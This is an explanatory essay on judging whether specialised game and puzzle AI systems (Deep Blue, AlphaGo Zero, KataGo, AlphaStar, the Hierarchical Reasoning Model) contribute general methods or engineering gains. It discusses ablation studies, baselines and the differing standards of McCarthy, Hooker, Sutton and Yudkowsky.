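# How to judge whether a specialised AI system yields a general algorithmic insight or only an engineering improvement

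## What do "general insight" and "engineering improvement" mean?

A specialised AI system is a program designed and tuned for one problem or a narrow family of problems. Well-known examples play Go or backgammon, prove olympiad geometry theorems or predict the shapes of proteins. Researchers have used games for this work since the 1950s. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), they do so because the rules keep the problem small and because wins and losses give an undisputed measure of progress.

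When a specialised AI system succeeds, people disagree about whether it has contributed a method that will work elsewhere or a well-built version of known methods. Research funders need to know which it is when they choose between another specialised project and work on general methods. So do engineers hoping to reuse part of a Go program for another task, and forecasters judging whether a result in one field is evidence about progress in another.

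Suppose that a new Go program appears and beats every other. The result does not identify its own cause. Several explanations are open, and more than one may hold:

- The developers found a new algorithm, that is, a better procedure for learning or for choosing moves.
- They wrote domain knowledge into the program, meaning facts about Go itself.
- They used more compute (calculation for training or running the system). The bills differ enormously. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, puts the training of Facebook's program ELF OpenGo at about 74 years of work for a single graphics processor. Wu's own program, KataGo, overtook it with about 1.4.
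- They had more or better data. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from 30 million positions in expert games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).
- Their implementation was better: faster code, luckier settings, fewer mistakes. Bugs slowed the first 10 to 15% of the training of Leela Zero, a volunteer project, as Wu notes.
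- They ran the program in a better harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, manages its memory and runs its outputs. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, report a striking case from a set of 100 small computer games. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of them in real time and 75% when the games paused while it computed.

A general insight is a procedure or finding that people learn from one problem and that also improves results on problems it wasn't designed for. An engineering improvement is a gain from better tuning, implementation, hardware, data or problem-specific knowledge, with no new method that carries over to other problems. Most successful systems contain some of each, so it makes more sense to judge each part of a gain than the system as a whole.

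"Engineering" is a neutral term here. Plaat attributes many of the field's best-known advances to experiment and engineering, including IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, the backgammon program TD-Gammon and AlphaGo, and he adds that much of the theory is still missing. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) says that developers commonly discover one part that works extremely well, build a complete system around it by trial and error, and only afterwards find out what they can simplify. It gives AlphaGo as a likely example. If so, a general method may emerge from a system that began as a collection of practical fixes. Engineering also has practical value, since a fifty-fold cut in the computation needed for training lets people without thousands of processors do research they otherwise could not.

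### How a Go program chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. A player captures a stone, or a connected chain of stones, by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who ends up with more of the board wins.

In Go, a ladder can begin when black stones nearly surround a single white stone near one corner. Black plays so that the white stone has only one free neighbouring point left, which threatens capture on the next turn. White extends to that point, Black threatens again from the other side, and as this repeats the white chain runs in a staircase across the board. If the path is clear, the chain reaches the edge and Black captures it. If a white stone already stands in the path, even near the opposite corner, the chain connects to it and escapes, leaving Black with a long trail of weak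 stones. So the right move in one corner can depend on a stone in another that the chain would reach only dozens of moves later.

The program looks ahead with tree search, which examines Black's possible moves, White's replies to each, Black's replies to those, and so on, with each choice forming a new branch. A Go position offers about 250 moves, so looking two moves ahead means examining about 62,500 lines of play, and looking four moves ahead means nearly four billion. No computer can reach the end of a long ladder by trying every move, even though each side has hardly any real choice inside the ladder.

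The search therefore has to stop early, and the program needs an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without looking further. Traditional chess programs add up weighted features:

h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s)

Here s is the position, each f is a feature such as the balance of pieces or the number of available moves, and each c is its weight. Programmers never found equivalent features for Go. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* attributes this to the way influence, territory and the survival of a group depend on the whole board. For example, when a ladder is halfway across the board, White may be lost even though a count of stones shows no problem with White's position.

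Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, worked around the gap by playing random games from a position and averaging the results. It raised programs to strong amateur level, where their progress stalled. Developers later added neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that are set by training on examples. A policy network takes a position and returns a probability for each move. A value network estimates the chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero, which succeeded AlphaGo in 2017, used one network for both, f(s) = (p, v), where p is the list of move probabilities and v is the estimated chance of winning. In the ladder, a good policy output concentrates on the one or two moves that matter at each step, so the search can follow the staircase a long way down. A good value output is high for Black if the path is clear and low if a white stone blocks it.

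A formula ties these outputs to the search. KataGo's search goes down the tree again and again, and at each position it takes the move c with the highest score:

score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value found so far below that move, P(c) is the policy network's probability for it, N(c) is the number of earlier visits to it, and the total is the number of visits to all moves from that position. Suppose the total is 100. Move A has an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 80 visits, which gives 0.58. Move B has an average value of 0.45, a probability of 0.3 and 15 visits, which gives 0.66. The search visits B next because it has explored B less. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and the choice comes to depend on the average values.

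In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a reward (in Go, the result of the game), and training shifts it towards actions that bring more reward, without a list of correct moves. In self-play, the program plays against itself or one of its earlier versions. KataGo plays games this way and, for selected positions, records the eventual winner and how the search divided its visits among the moves. Training then moves the network's policy output towards that division and its value output towards the actual result. Because the search looks ahead, its choice is usually better than the network's first guess, and a better network makes the next search stronger. KataGo started with random moves and played 4.2 million games in 19 days.

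One weakness of this method is that a game of several hundred moves yields only a win or a loss, so when a failed ladder causes a defeat, the result doesn't show where the trouble began. Teachers show ladders to beginners, but ELF OpenGo, which learned by self-play, often mishandled them, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). Wu helped KataGo by giving its network markers for stones that a ladder can capture. This is pure domain knowledge, which speeds up learning in Go but has no use in chess.

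KataGo helps define the two terms because Wu sorted its techniques into general and Go-specific ones and measured how much longer training took without each. One of the four general techniques varies the amount of search from move to move, so that the same compute yields more finished games. If the effects multiply, the general techniques together speed up training by a factor of about 3.6, the Go-specific ones by about 2.6, and all of them by roughly 9. KataGo's total advantage over ELF OpenGo was a factor of about 50. Wu suspects that his two-day test runs were too short to show the techniques' full effect, and he attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation.

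Wu says only that the techniques in his "general" group "might directly transfer" to other problems, and he tested them only in Go. A technique that uses nothing specific to Go is a candidate for a general insight, and it becomes one when it improves results on another problem.

### What can carry over

People who call a system general may mean that its trained model works on new problems, that others can rerun its training or search procedure on new problems, or that researchers learned something from it about what works. These claims need different evidence.

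A trained model is general if it can handle problems that were absent from its training. KataGo's network is general to a small degree, since it plays on boards from 9-by-9 to 19-by-19 and under several sets of rules, but it cannot play chess. Most rebuilt versions of DeepMind's Go programs allow only one board size. Luo and colleagues cite a broader model, DeepMind's Gato, which uses a single network for Atari video games, robotics and language, but they insist that sharing one network among many known tasks does not establish success on an unknown one. Even small changes can break a trained policy (the learned rule for choosing actions), as happened in experiments with Atari games when only the mode of play within the same game changed. A newer study of 120 training configurations found that skill with the controls carried over widely, while gains tied to particular game worlds were limited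 to those worlds and closely related ones.

A procedure can be general even when every model it produces is narrow. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method, uses one training configuration on more than 150 tasks but learns a separate model and policy for each. AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero, likewise trained from scratch for each of chess, shogi and Go. Luo and colleagues call this algorithm reuse and strictly distinguish it from the transfer of a trained policy. Saying that "the same system plays chess and Go" blurs this distinction, because it is true only of AlphaZero's procedure, not of its trained networks. Even with a reused algorithm, AlphaZero needs the rules of each new game in advance, and DreamerV3 has to learn a model of how each new environment behaves.

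A finding can apply to other problems even when the code and the trained network do not. KataGo's network learns to predict who will own each point of the board at the end of the game, as well as who will win, so training gives it direct feedback about any region it misjudges. Removing this prediction and a related prediction of the score made training take 1.65 times as long, the largest effect of any technique Wu removed. Ownership of points is a Go concept, and Wu classifies the technique as specific to Go. But he draws a wider lesson that when an outcome is made up of smaller events, training a network to predict those events as well is likely to help. He doubts that he was the first to notice this, and says that the rule may not always apply. This may be the most general idea in the paper, but it remains a conjecture until somebody tests it on other problems. Researchers disagree about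 how many other problems would be enough.

### Ablation, baseline, transfer and reproduction

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much the result depends on it. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) reports an early one, on a network that predicts human players' moves. The full network predicted the player's actual move 36.77% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.65% without information about the free points next to each chain, and to 33.45% without any of the extra features. Without the marking of the board's edge, accuracy rose slightly to 36.81%, although two other measures of the network's predictions got slightly worse.

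A baseline is a simpler or older method that researchers run on the same task for comparison. It guards against crediting a new method with something the baseline could already do. Luo and colleagues describe a recent comparison on Atari games in which agents trained with an established reinforcement learning algorithm came first on 14 of 16 games, ahead of modern models that combine vision and language.

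Transfer is the success of a method or a trained model on a problem other than the one its developers built it for. Its significance depends on how the new problem differs from the old one, and on whether the system had demonstrations or further training on the new problem before the test. In a game, for example, a new map keeps the rules and controls, while a new mode may change the objectives or the rules. A new game may change all of these, or it may share most of its controls with the old one.

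Reproducing a system means rebuilding it independently to check its results and find out what they depend on. ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero are reproductions that reached a high level of play, which is good evidence that DeepMind's basic recipe works when other groups implement it. Plaat says that AlphaGo Zero's settings are public but the reasons for them are not always clear, and that groups rebuilding it spent much of their time on tuning.

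## By what standard should an insight count as general?

When a specialised system first succeeds, people judge how general its methods are before many have had time to try them on other problems. Much of their disagreement comes from the standards they use. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is a convenient case for comparing those standards. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, and critics immediately began arguing about how significant the victory was.

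### The parts of Deep Blue

Deep Blue chose its moves by alpha-beta search, a form of tree search from the early decades of computer chess. Suppose the program is playing White, scores positions in pawns, and is comparing two moves. It has already found that Black's best reply to move A leaves White one pawn ahead. It then turns to move B, and the first reply it examines leaves White two pawns behind. Black can do at least that well against B, so B is worse than A. The program skips Black's remaining replies to B because they could not change its choice.

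The saving can be enormous. If every position offers 38 legal moves, about the average for chess, looking four moves ahead leads to 38⁴ final positions, or about 2.1 million. If the program always happened to try the best move first, alpha-beta search would need only

38² + 38² − 1 = 2,887

of them. Real programs have to guess the order, but good ones come within a small factor of the minimum.

Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips, spread over the 30 nodes of an IBM supercomputer, that together examined about 200 million positions per second. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, recalls in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that one of his goals for an earlier machine, Deep Thought, was to see what would happen if a chess machine like Belle, from the early 1980s, ran about a thousand times faster.

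Besides designing for speed, the team set out to put every evaluation term from the chess books onto the chip. They added terms for the known weaknesses of computer players and left connections for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared. Grandmasters advised them. The project took eight years at IBM and four before that.

### McCarthy and the racing fruit flies

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that most work on computer chess had little scientific value. His paper *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989) takes up the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's description of chess as the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. Geneticists study fruit flies, which breed quickly and are easy to keep in large numbers, to learn about heredity in general, and McCarthy wanted chess to serve AI in the same way. By his standard, work on a game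 is science if it reveals reasoning mechanisms that machines will need for harder problems, and playing strength alone is not enough.

A month after Kasparov's defeat, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, compared computer chess to what genetics might have become if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. They would have produced some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." In a 1989 draft, he had blamed incentives, since the tournament calendar encouraged people to plan one to three years ahead and the makers of commercial chess machines had reasons to keep their improvements obscure. The best results had come from attention to chess-specific detail and from faster hardware.

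McCarthy names three mechanisms that human players use and that, in his view, programs will need on harder problems:

- Forward pruning means discarding unpromising moves without examining what follows from them. Early programs did this and sometimes threw away good moves. Around 1969 programmers turned to examining every move, which faster computers could manage because a chess position offers only about 40. (Alpha-beta search is different, since it skips only what cannot affect the choice.) McCarthy adds in a footnote that he had heard that Deep Blue did some forward pruning deep in its tree.
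- Reasoning by analogy spares a player from refuting the same bad idea repeatedly. An early Soviet program rejected a move if it had found a similar one bad in a parallel position, unless it noticed something that might rescue the move. Later programs dropped the technique and, by McCarthy's account, spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.
- Partitioning means analysing parts of a position somewhat separately, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and then considering how they interact. Chess programs did not do this. McCarthy imagines chess on a board 8 squares by 32, where people would play almost as well as usual while programs would be unable to search deeply.

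As a remedy, he proposed in 1989 that judges choose critical positions and see which program could answer questions about them after examining the fewest positions. In 1997 he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on a single design of personal computer. Such limits would stop anyone from winning with bigger hardware, but a program could still win with better-tuned chess knowledge, so a victory could still be an engineering improvement.

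McCarthy also argued, in *AI as Sport*, that Go programs were weak because partitioning was "absolutely necessary for Go" and nobody knew how to make computers do it effectively. AlphaGo and its successors later beat the best human players, although their developers never wrote a partitioning procedure. The networks may have learned to partition by themselves, and KataGo's training to predict the owner of each point does reward attention to separate regions. Even if the networks did learn this, McCarthy was wrong that researchers had to solve the problem before Go programs could become strong.

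He was more accurate about forward pruning. He argued that even a computer must prune in Go, where a position can have up to 361 moves. The policy network does something similar when it steers the search towards a handful of moves. So one of his mechanisms did return in a harder game, though programs acquired it through training and not from a study of how people think.

### What chess research gave to other fields

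The racing-fly comparison leaves out the general techniques that came out of computer chess. Chess programmers developed iterative deepening, in which a program searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and uses each result to decide which moves to try first in the next round. They also made heavy use of transposition tables, which store the scores of positions already examined so that the program needn't repeat the work when a different order of moves leads to the same position. Neither technique depends on chess, and both became standard in other kinds of search. Researchers in other fields reinvented many such techniques without knowing that chess programmers already had them. Those techniques are general, but the other fields didn't learn them from chess, which makes the influence of chess research hard to measure.

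Computer chess as a field passes the test of use elsewhere more easily than Deep Blue does, because most of the search techniques used outside chess were already decades old when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The historian Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, nevertheless finds that computer chess produced little fundamental theory. The choice of the fruit fly helped geneticists study how traits pass between generations, while embryology was neglected. He argues that the success of deep search in chess tournaments similarly distracted AI researchers from techniques that would have generalised better. The argument is plausible but hard to check, since nobody knows what those researchers would have found otherwise.

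In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) agrees that the machine was narrow, since it could win a game of chess but couldn't recognise a chess piece, but he rejects the complaint that it merely searched "blindly". He argues that if a grandmaster's skill consists largely of comparing the current position with 10,000 remembered ones, people call this insight because the player is unaware of the comparisons. A computer doing the same thing would look laborious. If McDermott is right, a method's resemblance to conscious human thought is poor evidence of its generality, and McCarthy's list of mechanisms is less persuasive.

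McDermott expected AI to advance through many small improvements. He counted neural networks, like game-tree search, among the tools that worked some of the time. Given what neural networks have done since, his remark shows how hard it is to judge a method's range early on.

### Hooker on contests and experiments

*Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995), published two years before Kasparov's defeat, explains why a match of this sort leaves the question open. Hooker was writing about algorithms for logic and optimisation. When two of them compete, each contains the cleverest devices its designers could think of, so the result shows which is better but not why. Hooker calls this competitive testing and compares it to a structural engineering in which the only experiments are competitions between complete bridges. He thinks contests are suitable for development, but research needs controlled experiments,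 which change one factor and hold the others constant.

Hooker's main example is the satisfiability problem, in which the task is to find true or false values for variables that make every statement in a set of logical statements true. A common algorithm sets one variable to true, simplifies the statements, moves on to another variable, and goes back to try "false" when it meets a contradiction. Its success seemed to depend heavily on the rule for choosing the next variable. Hooker and a colleague put different rules into plain programs to test whether a good rule works by picking the branch most likely to contain a solution or by simplifying the remaining problem as much as possible. The results contradicted the predictions of the first explanation and matched those of the second.

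The study took a first step towards explaining why some rules work, which can help people design better ones. By the usual norms it had contributed nothing, because other researchers had already published faster programs. Hooker counted the positions in the search tree instead of measuring running time, much as McCarthy wanted to do in chess. Both measures remove the advantage of a faster machine.

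Hsu's question about a thousandfold increase in speed describes a controlled experiment in which only the machine's speed changes. The matches between Kasparov and Deep Blue could not answer it, because the team made a major revision of the chip between his win in 1996 and his loss in 1997. Nobody can tell from the two scores which change mattered. Six games were also too few to establish which player was better, let alone why.

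Hooker warns that standard test problems can also mislead. Problems tend to enter a collection because a published algorithm solved them, and new algorithms must then do well on the same collection to get published, which puts methods with different strengths at a disadvantage. He cites the suggestion that interior point methods, a family of algorithms for linear programming, might have looked too unpromising to pursue if they had arrived a couple of years later, after the established programs had improved. Doing poorly in an early comparison is therefore weak evidence against a new idea.

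Explaining why a technique works does not show that it is general. A careful experiment could establish that a chess technique works because of some peculiarity of chess. Hooker's method identifies what is worth testing on other problems, but those tests still have to be run.

### Sutton's reversal

Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, reads the history of chess in almost the opposite way to McCarthy. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he counts methods as general if they keep improving as computation increases, and he names two, search and learning. He argues that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a general method using far more computation eventually overtakes their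 work.

For Sutton, the main lesson of 1997 is the value of what McCarthy had called substituting computer power for thought. He says that chess researchers who had relied on human knowledge "were not good losers" and dismissed brute force as not being a general strategy. He finds the same pattern in Go some twenty years later, and in speech recognition, where statistical methods in the 1970s beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

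Deep Blue fits this history imperfectly. Its search was general, but its designers also filled its evaluation function with chess knowledge, and Sutton himself notes that learning played no big role in the program. Methods, data and hardware all changed together in the historical record he uses as evidence, so by Hooker's standard that record suggests a hypothesis about scaling but does not test it.

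It is also hard to say in general whether a method will keep improving with more computing power, because that depends on the kind of problem. Even with perfect move ordering, each additional move of look-ahead multiplies the work of alpha-beta search by about √38, or 6, in chess and by about √250, or 16, in Go. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look almost four moves further ahead in chess but only about two and a half in Go. Go programmers also lacked a good function for evaluating the positions the search reached. As a result, alpha-beta search scaled well in chess and badly in Go.

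DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how wide a range of problems is suited to search and learning. Sutton gives no boundary. He acknowledges that modern image-recognition networks keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image. Convolution builds in an assumption about images, though a much broader one than a list of chess terms.

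KataGo's ladder markers are the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton expects to help early and matter less later. Wu's test runs are consistent with an early benefit, but they were too short to show whether the markers matter less later.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and AlphaGo Zero

Another long-running argument, about how suddenly AI might advance, depended partly on whether strong AI needs a few general ideas or many specialised ones. According to Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that "architecture", the overall design of a system, mattered much. He gave more weight to accumulated domain knowledge and to special-purpose components, which he expected many companies to build for one another. If he was right, no single laboratory should pull far ahead.

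Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view. The program used a single network with no handcrafted features, learned from no human games, and passed human level after three days of self-play. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got a stronger player. Yudkowsky's standard is, in effect, simplicity. The less problem-specific material a strong system needs, the more its success supports general methods. Deep Blue, with its chips and its terms taken from chess books, fits Hanson's view much better.

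One objection is that a simple design can succeed at Go because the rules give a perfect simulation of the game, so a program can practise without limit, and every game ends with a clear result. Yudkowsky accepts that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI, but he answers that human beings still took centuries to learn to play well. That shows Go is hard for people, but not that the same design would succeed where practice is slow or where nobody can score the outcome.

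A single success is also consistent with two different trends. Neural networks might be replacing many complicated systems with fewer, simpler ones, in which case the simplification should continue on harder problems. Or a newly practical technique might be succeeding on its easiest applications first, in which case later progress should require more components and special cases. People who favoured the first explanation pointed out that similar networks had already transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games, so AlphaGo Zero was more like a third or fourth data point than a single one. This is a fair point, but all of those tasks have clear scores, so they provide little evidence about problems that lack one.

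Yudkowsky also attributed the absence of rivals to Google's special processors, expertise confined to DeepMind, or both. ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero later showed that outsiders could reproduce the method, though a simple design can be very expensive to train, as ELF OpenGo was.

### The dispute over AlphaStar

In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top rank in the video game StarCraft II, and placed above 99.8% of players. Players gather resources, build bases and fight in real time, and each player sees only what their own units can see. In the argument that followed, people applied another standard, which was whether a particular missing ability had appeared.

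The ability was causal reasoning, which here meant working out that if I do this, my opponent can do that, so I had better do something else. A critic who had long followed the game granted that reinforcement learning had never before succeeded in such a vast space of possibilities. But he thought AlphaStar was executing a few fixed plans with superb control and reacting poorly to unfamiliar plans. In one game it trapped its new units behind its own factories. Factories in StarCraft can lift off the ground, which would have let the units out, but AlphaStar destroyed one of the buildings instead and began rebuilding it before the units could leave.

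Others replied by asking what "genuine" causal reasoning meant. Even without tree search, AlphaGo Zero's network plays Go at a professional level in positions that did not appear in its training, which is hard to explain as a list of stock responses. Causal reasoning may be another kind of computation that training can discover, though perhaps at great expense. If the real world has an even larger space of possibilities than StarCraft, learning to handle large spaces is itself progress towards generality.

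Further games didn't settle the dispute, because without an agreed test for reasoning, each side could fit the results to its position. AlphaStar won four of five exhibition games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, but another player at the same event reportedly beat it seven games to three. The critic withdrew his suggestion that DeepMind had given up on the game but kept his view about reasoning.

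*Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) adds evidence from a small-scale rebuild of the system and from 90 published game recordings. Liu first argues that DeepMind made the problem easier than the one it originally posed. DeepMind had planned for programs to play as people do, looking at a screen and selecting units by their position on it. AlphaStar instead received a list of units from the game engine and chose from that. In a simple resource-gathering exercise, using the list reduced the number of possible actions by a factor of about two billion. Liu's program learned the exercise with the list but made no visible progress with the human interface.

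AlphaStar also drew on human play in three ways. It began by imitating recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it lost reward when its build order or mix of units departed from a human example, and a further penalty kept it close to the policy it had learned by imitation. Liu argues that these aids stabilised training but discouraged exploration, and that the build-order reward may have little use outside StarCraft. These aids count against the system by both Sutton's standard and Yudkowsky's.

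Some of AlphaStar's strength came from execution. In one version's games, it made about 124 useful actions per minute, excluding camera movements, compared with 78 for its human opponents.

Liu agrees with the critic about reasoning. In one recording, AlphaStar's army advanced and retreated for minutes while invisible enemy units attacked it. AlphaStar never built the unit that would have revealed the attackers, although it had everything it needed to do so. Liu concludes that AlphaStar cannot deduce a tactic from the rules if the tactic did not appear in human recordings or its own training. The episode suggests this, but a gap in training would produce the same behaviour. Hooker's method could help separate the two explanations by varying how often invisible units appear in training, then testing the program against a new type of invisible unit. Liu's small-scale rebuilding could not settle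 the question for the full system.

### Where the standards agree and conflict

McCarthy, Hooker, Sutton and Yudkowsky would all refuse to infer a general insight from a victory alone. McCarthy, Sutton and Yudkowsky would also treat Deep Blue's chess-book terms as an engineering improvement, and Hooker would at least want them tested separately.

The standards differ on brute-force search, which McCarthy considered a scientific disappointment and Sutton considers a general method. AlphaGo Zero does well by Sutton's and Yudkowsky's standards. By McCarthy's, the result is mixed, because the program searched selectively but was not taught to partition the board. Hooker's standard can't be applied until somebody has varied the program's parts. AlphaStar's learning method makes good use of large amounts of computation, which counts in its favour by Sutton's standard, but its critics reject it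 because it lacks an ability they consider essential.

Some of these conflicts are only apparent, since a method can scale before anyone understands why, and a sound explanation can apply to only one game. Trying a technique on other problems resolves more of these conflicts than arguing over the original victory. Transposition tables, for example, involve none of the human-like reasoning McCarthy was looking for, but they save work in any search that can reach the same state by two routes.

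## Which part of the system produced the result?

Hooker advised changing one factor in an algorithm and holding the others constant. With a learning system, researchers usually do this by ablation, which means removing or replacing one part. In 2025 a small puzzle-solving network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, drew millions of views online for its brain-inspired design. Outsiders then ran ablations and traced most of its success to a part other than that design.

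### How to run an ablation

Suppose that a program solves more puzzles than its predecessor, and its developers credit a new memory module. A careful test takes four steps:

1. Take the module out and train the system again. Switching it off in a finished system is a different experiment, because the other parts have learned to rely on it.
2. Put a plain substitute in its place. The module brought extra parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and extra calculation, so without it the system is smaller as well as simpler. A standard layer of the same size keeps the size constant.
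3. Retune the settings, such as how strongly each training example adjusts the network. The developers chose them with the module in place, and they may suit the reduced system badly.
4. Train each version several times from different random starting points. If identical runs differ by three points, a single two-point loss means very little.

Training is expensive, so published ablations often skip some of these steps. Skipping the second or third step tends to make the removed part look more important than it is.

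### Why removing one part at a time can mislead

Even a careful ablation can mislead if the parts affect one another. In this invented example, a system has two special parts, A and B, and researchers score all four versions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 40 |
| A alone | 45 |
| B alone | 50 |
| Both parts | 70 |

Suppose adding components A and B to a bare system raises its score by 30 points. Removing A from the full system lowers the score by 20, and removing B lowers it by 25. Those drops total 45 points, more than the whole gain, because 15 points appear only when A and B are both present, and each removal counts them in full. Adding A alone to the bare system raises the score by 5, and adding B alone raises it by 10. Together these account for only half the gain, because they leave out the 15 shared points.

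One way to divide the 30-point gain is to average each part's contribution over the possible orders of adding them. If A comes first, it adds 5 points and B then adds 25. If B comes first, it adds 10 and A then adds 20. On average, A adds 12.5 and B adds 17.5. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values. By convention, they split equally the 15 points that appear only when both parts are present, but no measurement shows that half of those points are due to A.

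Parts can also duplicate each other. If the system scored 70 with A alone, B alone or both, removing either one would not lower the score, and someone who tried only single removals would conclude that neither mattered. Testing every combination avoids both mistakes, but the number of versions doubles with each added part, so ten parts require 1,024 versions.

### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

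ARC-AGI-1 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each task gives two or three example pairs, each showing a grid before and after some transformation. The solver has to infer the rule, such as filling every closed outline with yellow, and apply it to a new grid in at most two attempts.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, reported that their network (HRM for short) solved 40.3% of these tasks, a figure often quoted as 41%. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model, scored 34.5%. HRM had 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 tasks, without any earlier training on text. Four of its features matter here:

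- It has two modules, a fast low-level one (L) and a slow high-level one (H). Each carries a state, which is a set of numbers that it updates as it works. L updates its state twice using the puzzle and H's state, then H updates once using L's result, and the whole cycle runs twice.
- An outer refinement loop surrounds the modules. After each pass the network produces an answer and a score for whether to stop. If it continues, the next pass starts from the states that the last one left, for up to 16 passes. In training, the system compares the answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the network each time.
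- Augmentation turns each task into as many as 1,000 variants by rotating, flipping, shifting or recolouring the grids. At test time, HRM answers all the variants, reverses the changes and submits the two most common answers.
- Every variant of a task has a puzzle identifier, a label that the network converts into learned numbers. When HRM solves a test grid, it receives only that grid and the identifier. It doesn't receive the example pairs, so it must have learned the rule for that identifier during training.

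In symbols, if x is the encoded puzzle, the updates are

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

where z_L and z_H are the two states and f_L and f_H are the modules.

Wang and colleagues credited HRM's performance to its hierarchy of slow planning and fast detailed work. In their comparison, HRM scored roughly twice as high as a transformer of the same size, the type of network behind most language models. But they report that HRM also had a learned stopping rule that the transformer lacked, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the hierarchy.

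The HRM paper also cited a resemblance to the brain as evidence for the hierarchy. After training, H's state varied along about three times as many independent dimensions as L's, while an untrained HRM showed no such difference. Published data on the mouse cortex showed a similar pattern. This evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledged, so it cannot establish that the hierarchy raised the score.

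### What ARC Prize's tests found

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM independently and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden tasks, nine points below its score on the public tasks. ARC Prize considered this drop to be on the high side of normal variation, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. Chance may also explain part of it, because a score like this on 100 tasks has a standard error of nearly 5 points. If HRM had merely fitted the public tasks, its score might have fallen to 10% or less. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored only 2%.

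ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system. The transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM, and the two scored the same when limited to a single pass through the outer loop. The 5-point gap may overstate the value of the hierarchy, because nobody had tuned the transformer and HRM used more compute.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, reached the same conclusion by removing H and doubling the number of layers in L. Their version did about as well as the original and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

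The outer loop mattered far more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. ARC Prize also found that a network trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time still beat a network trained with one pass by more than 15 points, so the loop helped more by improving training than by adding passes at test time. The learned stopping rule changed the score by only a few points compared with always making 16 passes.

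ARC Prize also changed the training data. HRM originally trained on 960 tasks, including the example pairs (but not the test answers) of the 400 evaluation tasks. When ARC Prize trained it on those 400 alone, it still scored 31%, so the other 560 tasks had contributed about 10 points. Most of the score came from learning the rule of each target task from its own examples, although the 400 tasks could still help one another. ARC Prize guessed that training on each task separately would yield about 21%, the score of an earlier system that worked this way, but didn't have time to try it.

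The trained network is therefore narrow. It cannot attempt a new task until somebody adds the task's examples to the training data and retrains the network. If HRM contains a general insight, that insight is in the training procedure.

Augmentation was also essential, though 300 variants per task did nearly as well as 1,000, and 30 came within 4% of the best result.

### The case for the original authors

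A tiny network did solve about a third of the hidden tasks, at a cost of $1.48 each, and Wang and colleagues released the code that made the outside tests possible. The ablations indicated that the loop, rather than the hierarchy, deserved the credit. Wang and colleagues had built the loop too, although ARC Prize found it "under-documented". Developers can therefore have a good idea but credit the wrong part of the system for the result.

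It is less clear that the idea was new. ARC Prize notes that the Universal Transformer, an earlier network, also passed its work through the same layers repeatedly and learned when to stop. Ge and colleagues compare HRM's training to that of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. HRM's contribution may have been to show that such a loop works unusually well with very little training data.

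The finding also holds outside ARC. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared networks on very hard Sudoku puzzles. A transformer with one pass left more than 30 cells wrong on average. A transformer that had no hierarchy but repeatedly refined its own state improved steadily over 16 steps and solved slightly more puzzles than HRM.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

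If the loop was the useful part, a simpler system built around it should do as well. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) tested this in *Less is More* with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). She had complained that the lack of an ablation table in the HRM paper made it hard to tell what was helping.

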